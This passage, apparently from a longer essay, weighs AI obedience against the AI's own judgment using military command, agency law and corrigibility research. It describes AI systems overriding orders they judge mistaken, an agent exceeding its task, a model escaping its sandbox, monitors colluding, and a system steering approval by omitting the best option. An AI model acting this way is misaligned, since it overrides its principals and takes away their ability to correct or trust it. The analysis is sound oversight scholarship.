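A robot whose model leaves out something its commander values obeys less than it should, and can do worse than one that always obeys. If a commander sends his convoys by the longer road because the short one runs past a hospital, a robot that considers only time, fuel and the enemy will treat the order as a mistake and override it. More orders of the same kind will not correct the robot's error, because none of the factors it considers explains them.

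Extra, irrelevant features do less harm than missing ones. They make the robot more obedient than it needs to be, probably because it can find a goal that explains almost any order, but the robot still gains the full advantage eventually. Milli and colleagues therefore prefer a list of features that is too long to one that is too short.

The robot can also check whether its list of features is incomplete. It obeys the first ten orders regardless, and works out for each whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. The answer should nearly always be yes. If it is often no, the list is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

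Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. The advice is sensible, but the model does not show when "for now" ends. The check catches a missing concern only if that concern leads to orders that look odd. A robot that decides its own understanding is good enough is also making the kind of judgment obedience was meant to restrain. The human in the model cannot switch the robot off and places no value on being obeyed for its own sake. If he did value obedience itself, the robot's advantage would be smaller.

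### How obedience turns into the servant's own judgment

In an army, the informed-commander reading usually fills a small gap in the commander's knowledge, such as when a colonel hasn't heard that a bridge has fallen. The captain can predict fairly well what the colonel would order after learning about the bridge, because the colonel's other beliefs would stay the same.

Suppose the subordinate is an AI system that knows thousands of relevant facts its commander does not, and draws conclusions from them that he would need years of study to follow. A commander who knew all this and could use it would be a very different man, so the informed-commander reading has become the idealized reading. That man would order whatever the system concludes is best for the real commander, which means that "do what I would order if I knew what you know" now amounts to "do what you think best for me". The real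 commander's order is one clue to his goals, and the system needs it less as it collects better ones.

This argument is right about the commander's control but does not show that the system has abandoned his goals. Guderian wanted to reach the Channel whatever Kleist wanted, whereas the robot in the model has no goal except its owner's. The commander does lose the power to direct the system, and therefore to correct it if it has misunderstood him. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, describes the same difference in law. An agent is an extension of the person he works for, while a trustee is a substitute who acts in the beneficiary's best interests. A child with a good trustee may do very well without being able to direct him.

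A commander might accept that if the system is nearly always right. Suppose it departs from his orders a hundred times and is right in 99 cases, each worth 1 to him. If the remaining mistake loses him 50, he gains 49 overall. If it loses him 1,000, he ends up 901 behind. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a high success rate is not enough without some limit on the worst mistakes or some way of catching them. Copying makes this worse. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites the observation that developers can duplicate a trained system as often as they like. The same mistake may therefore occur in thousands of places at once, whereas captains tend to make different mistakes.

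### Keeping the task small

One reply is that a subordinate told to hold a bridge until noon needs to know the purpose, a few limits and some idea of when he has finished, but not everything his commander values. The purpose reading requires no more than that, and the order itself still matters because it defines the task.

The worked example supports this reply. If the commander narrows the task from ten possible actions to two, and the best action is still among them, his chance of ordering it rises from 15% to 62%. The value he gives up by insisting on obedience falls from 0.85 to 0.38, so the servant has less reason to overrule him.

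However, greater capability can give an agent more ways to carry out even a small task. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a hypothetical AI agent that is asked to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a ticket to Japan to get the ingredients. A simpler shopping program could not have made that mistake. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction gives a goal, a budget and a rough deadline, but not which site to use, whom to sell to or which sales methods are acceptable. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a system pursuing an incomplete objective will often push to an extreme whatever its user forgot to mention.

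The user can add limits, but he has to think of them first. Limits on what the agent can do are more reliable than limits written into the instruction, because they don't depend on the agent's interpretation. A card with a $50 limit stops the agent from buying the flight, however it interprets "supplies." Desai and Riedl emphasize such controls. An AI agent can buy something only through software that the seller provides, and that software can reject the purchase. They think this may make AI agents easier to restrain than human ones. That is plausible for shopping, but less so for a system that can bypass the software, as OpenAI's model did when it spent an hour getting out of its sandbox.

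### What agency law adds

American courts have long dealt with people who act for others on incomplete instructions. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), for which DeMott was the reporter, is the standard summary of the rules. An agent is someone who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty.

The agent's authority covers what the principal has said or implied, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. According to the passage reprinted in Open Casebook, these are the objectives "as the agent reasonably understands" them when deciding how to act. In Desai and Riedl's example, an employer tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask how. The assistant pays $150 for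 FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had the authority to use FedEx, because the job was urgent, FedEx is an ordinary choice and nobody had said to save money.

This is a purpose reading, but the assistant's belief must be reasonable for someone in his position as well as sincere. The law also partly supports the informed-commander reading, since DeMott writes that an agent must follow instructions as he reasonably understands the principal would wish at the moment of acting. But in one important case, the principal's likely wishes are a reason to stop. Kolt notes that an agent's authority can end when circumstances change so much that he should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer consent. The U.S. Army, by contrast, wants a captain in that position to find another way of achieving the intent. The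 law makes some allowance for emergencies, such as letting an agent who cannot reach his principal appoint someone to help protect the principal's interests.

The argument about the servant's own judgment has an answer in agency law, where the principal stays in charge. He can issue new instructions or dismiss the agent, however well the agent understands him, and he keeps this control even when he does not use it. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *4.4 Agent and Principal* refers to "control or right to control the manner and means" of the work. A commander who leaves the method to his subordinate therefore keeps control as long as he can still step in.

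The 2013 Supreme Court case *Hollingsworth v. Perry* shows that an agency relationship fails when nobody can step in to control the agent. California's voters had banned same-sex marriage by ballot initiative, and the state's officials declined to defend the ban in court. Its backers tried to defend it as agents of the people of California. They may have judged quite accurately what the voters wanted, but the Court ruled that they were not agents because, in a passage DeMott quotes, they "answer to no one; they decide for themselves, with no review".

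This reply is weak because a legal right to control someone is useful only to a principal who can exercise it. Desai and Riedl cite the Restatement's comment that the right presupposes a principal who can still assess the agent's work, instruct him and dismiss him. A court's declaration that a commander has this right would not enable him to judge work he does not understand. An AI system that no one could assess would be in much the same position as the backers of the initiative, even if it followed every instruction.

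### Making correction the aim

Corrigibility is a system's willingness to accept correction, including new instructions, changes to its design and shutdown. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose making it an AI system's only basic goal. The system would try to keep its principal able to understand, direct and correct it. It would do other work because the principal asked for it, and would seek advice before taking ambiguous or irreversible steps.

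In one short story that illustrates the idea, a principal tells the system to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the system gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms count this as a failure. The principal may have had a reason that he didn't mention, and if he suspected that the cans were contaminated, the system has now sent them to strangers. Yet the donation looks harmless on a purpose reading, since the pantry is empty either way, and on an informed-commander reading the principal might well be pleased.

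In another story, the system finds the refrigerator door open, closes it and tells the principal. This counts as a success even though nobody asked it to act, because the principal can reopen the door if he wanted it open but can't recover spoiled food. The system takes the initiative to preserve his options, which is a narrower freedom to act than the Army gives a captain.

In the model of Milli and colleagues, a robot treats an order as evidence about the goal and ignores the order once it has better evidence. Potham and Harms instead treat an order as part of the principal's power to correct the system, so disobeying even once weakens the power that the system is supposed to protect. The system should therefore obey an order it thinks mistaken, though it may first point out the mistake.

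A system this obedient would also obey a bad principal. In a third story the principal asks for a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and Potham and Harms count the system's refusal as a failure. American military law, by contrast, requires a soldier to refuse a plainly criminal order. Potham and Harms would deal with bad principals separately, by certifying the people who may command such systems and building in technical limits that no principal can lift. Their position is consistent, because a servant that refuses on moral grounds is also relying on its own judgment. But a great deal then depends on the people who choose the principals and set the limits. Anthropic takes a middle position by letting Claude refuse work but not sabotage it.

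The aim is also imprecise. In one of the stories, the system decides to learn English so that its principal can correct it more easily. It tells him and offers to stop, so no harm is done, but it has used its own judgment about what would empower him. Another system might conclude that its principal would direct it better with more sleep and different advisers, and arrange both. It would again be acting on an idealized reading, this time of the principal's control rather than his other goals. Requiring the system to stop when told to and not to interfere with changes to itself leaves less to interpret and is easier to test.

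Potham and Harms plan to train models of various sizes to see whether corrigibility lasts as capability grows, but they report no results. They hope corrigibility will reinforce itself, because a system with the goal of being correctable has a reason to become more so. That could happen, but only if training first produces that goal, and they argue that current methods tend to produce systems that merely look aligned.

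### What mission command relies on

These replies all leave a human in charge. He still needs a way to know what his subordinate is doing, and armies have never relied on a subordinate's good intentions alone for that.

Officers who attended the same schools use the same terms and share many unspoken concerns. An AI system can read every manual those schools ever issued, so it might avoid some of the misunderstandings in Shattuck's experiment, where officers disagreed about what "delay" meant. It has probably also come across nearly everything people care about, which should help with the missing features, but knowing that a concern exists does not ensure that the AI will give it enough weight. A colonel also predicts his captains by remembering what he was like as one, which he can't do with a language model. A commander and a far more capable AI should still be able to share a vocabulary,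 but the gap in capability will take away much of the commander's ability to predict what the AI will do.

An AI far more capable than its commander and the commander do not, by definition, have comparable competence. People already manage without it when they employ experts whose work they cannot judge. Kolt gives the example of a company that lacks the knowledge to tell whether an outside engineer has met the safety standards. The company can hire a second engineer to check the work, but if the first is an AI system more capable than any human, no human can fill that role. Kolt quotes three legal scholars on the "basic tautological challenge" of asking humans to monitor systems designed to outperform them.

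The commander's wider view has been one of the best reasons to obey an order that looks wrong. Ludendorff, for example, had reports from the centre that François had not seen. With AI systems this advantage can easily reverse, because one system can read every report that reaches headquarters and the general cannot. He could regain the wider view by giving each system only some of the reports, but that would make the systems somewhat less useful, and he would have to keep them apart, which OpenAI failed to do before the Hugging Face attack. Even without the wider view, a commander has the advantage of knowing what he wants, which the system does not. In the model of Milli and colleagues, this advantage also shrinks with every order he gives.

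Review afterwards works better, at least in part. Kolt points out that developers can design AI agents to keep detailed records automatically, so in some ways their work is easier to trace than a person's. People can also check many results without understanding how the system achieved them. Anyone can see whether the casualty reached the hospital, but it is much harder to tell whether a business decision was sound, or whether the system met a target by neglecting something nobody measured. If the system writes its own summaries, its commander has the problem that Guderian's superiors had when he controlled what they heard. Review can also come too late, as it did for the Japanese cabinet in 1931. It works best when a layman can see the results and someone can still undo them.

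Most sanctions lose their force against an AI because they rely on fears that human agents have for their money, freedom and reputation. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money". Developers could try to make a system care about these things, but a system with its own wealth to protect would have the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Desai and Riedl add that the negative scores used in training are not a form of pain and should not be mistaken for punishment.

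A developer can still do something like dismiss an AI system by withdrawing or retraining it. No army has ever been able to retrain a general's character. Retraining can work even if the system doesn't fear it, but someone has to notice the fault first. Kolt also warns that shutting a system down may be very costly once people rely on it, or difficult if it can resist. Courts can still punish the people who build and deploy AI systems, which gives those people a reason to be careful but doesn't help them see a mistake they can't understand.

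The last support is other subordinates. A general who doubts one officer's report can ask another, and each has some reason to expose the other's errors. The German tank generals distorted their reports to damage their rivals, but a commander with several biased accounts is still better off than one with a single account. This support could keep working as the gap between AI and commander grows, because the AI that monitors can be as capable as the one it monitors. Kolt calls the use of AI agents to monitor other AI agents promising but potentially perilous. The monitors may share the faults of the systems they check or collude with them, and people who trust the monitors may stop checking the systems themselves.

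In the Hugging Face attack, even the agents that refused to join in did not alert a human, which is some reason for caution. Rival systems help most when different developers have trained them on different data, and when neither gains by agreeing with the other. Their disagreements are then useful even to a commander who could not have produced either answer. If two systems disagree about whether a bridge will bear a tank, he knows where to send an engineer. He learns much less if both predict that it will hold, because they may have made the same mistake.

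### When the servant frames the question

The simplest reply to the argument about the servant's own judgment is that the servant can ask first, as Perkins did in Baghdad. A system can inform its commander and hear his answer instead of having to predict what he would say if he were better informed. Kolt reports a proposal to train agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, partly because such agents would ask more often.

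However, the system also decides what to put in the question. In the story of the evacuated casualty, the ambulance offered its commander three routes and he chose one. If there had been a better fourth route, he would not have known.

The formula from the worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose the best plan is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.5 and a terrible one −5. With β at 2, the commander picks the mediocre plan 43% of the time from the full list and 94% of the time if the system leaves out the best plan. Lowering β to 0.2 makes him more careful, but that protects him only if the list is complete. He then picks the mediocre plan just 8% of the time from the full list, but almost always from the shortened one. A system could therefore get his approval for the mediocre plan without lying, by leaving out the best one.

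Agency law's rule on consent addresses part of this problem. A principal can consent to something that would otherwise breach his agent's duty, but DeMott explains that the consent must concern a specific act, or a type of act the principal could reasonably expect. The agent must also have dealt fairly and disclosed every fact that he knew or should have known would affect the principal's judgment. By that standard, approval would not count if the agent obtained it by hiding the best plan.

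The rule is difficult to apply to a system that knows far more than its principal. The system cannot tell the principal everything, so it has to choose which facts are material, and even an honest system may choose badly. Desai and Riedl think developers can require software to report information and leave it little room to disobey. Developers can certainly make the software log its actions. But selecting the facts that would change a commander's mind takes judgment, and a commander who could check the selection would hardly need it. Kolt adds that researchers still cannot reliably establish what an AI system knows, which makes it hard to prove that the system withheld something.

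A commander can still make the question harder to manipulate. He can insist that the list always include doing nothing, and have a second system draw up its own list before it sees the first. He can also ask what each plan will lead to by a certain date, in terms he can check himself. François made such a prediction at Usdau when he said he would need his guns. These precautions take time, so he would have to save them for decisions that are important or hard to reverse.

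Asking the commander is still most useful when the AI's decision depends on what he wants. If an AI driving an ambulance must either expose the unit or risk the casualty's life, its greater intelligence does not entitle it to decide which matters more. Asking him is much less useful for establishing whether the danger is as great as the AI reports. The commander needs another source to check that, and if the only one available is a second AI, he may not be able to tell whether it has made the same mistake.
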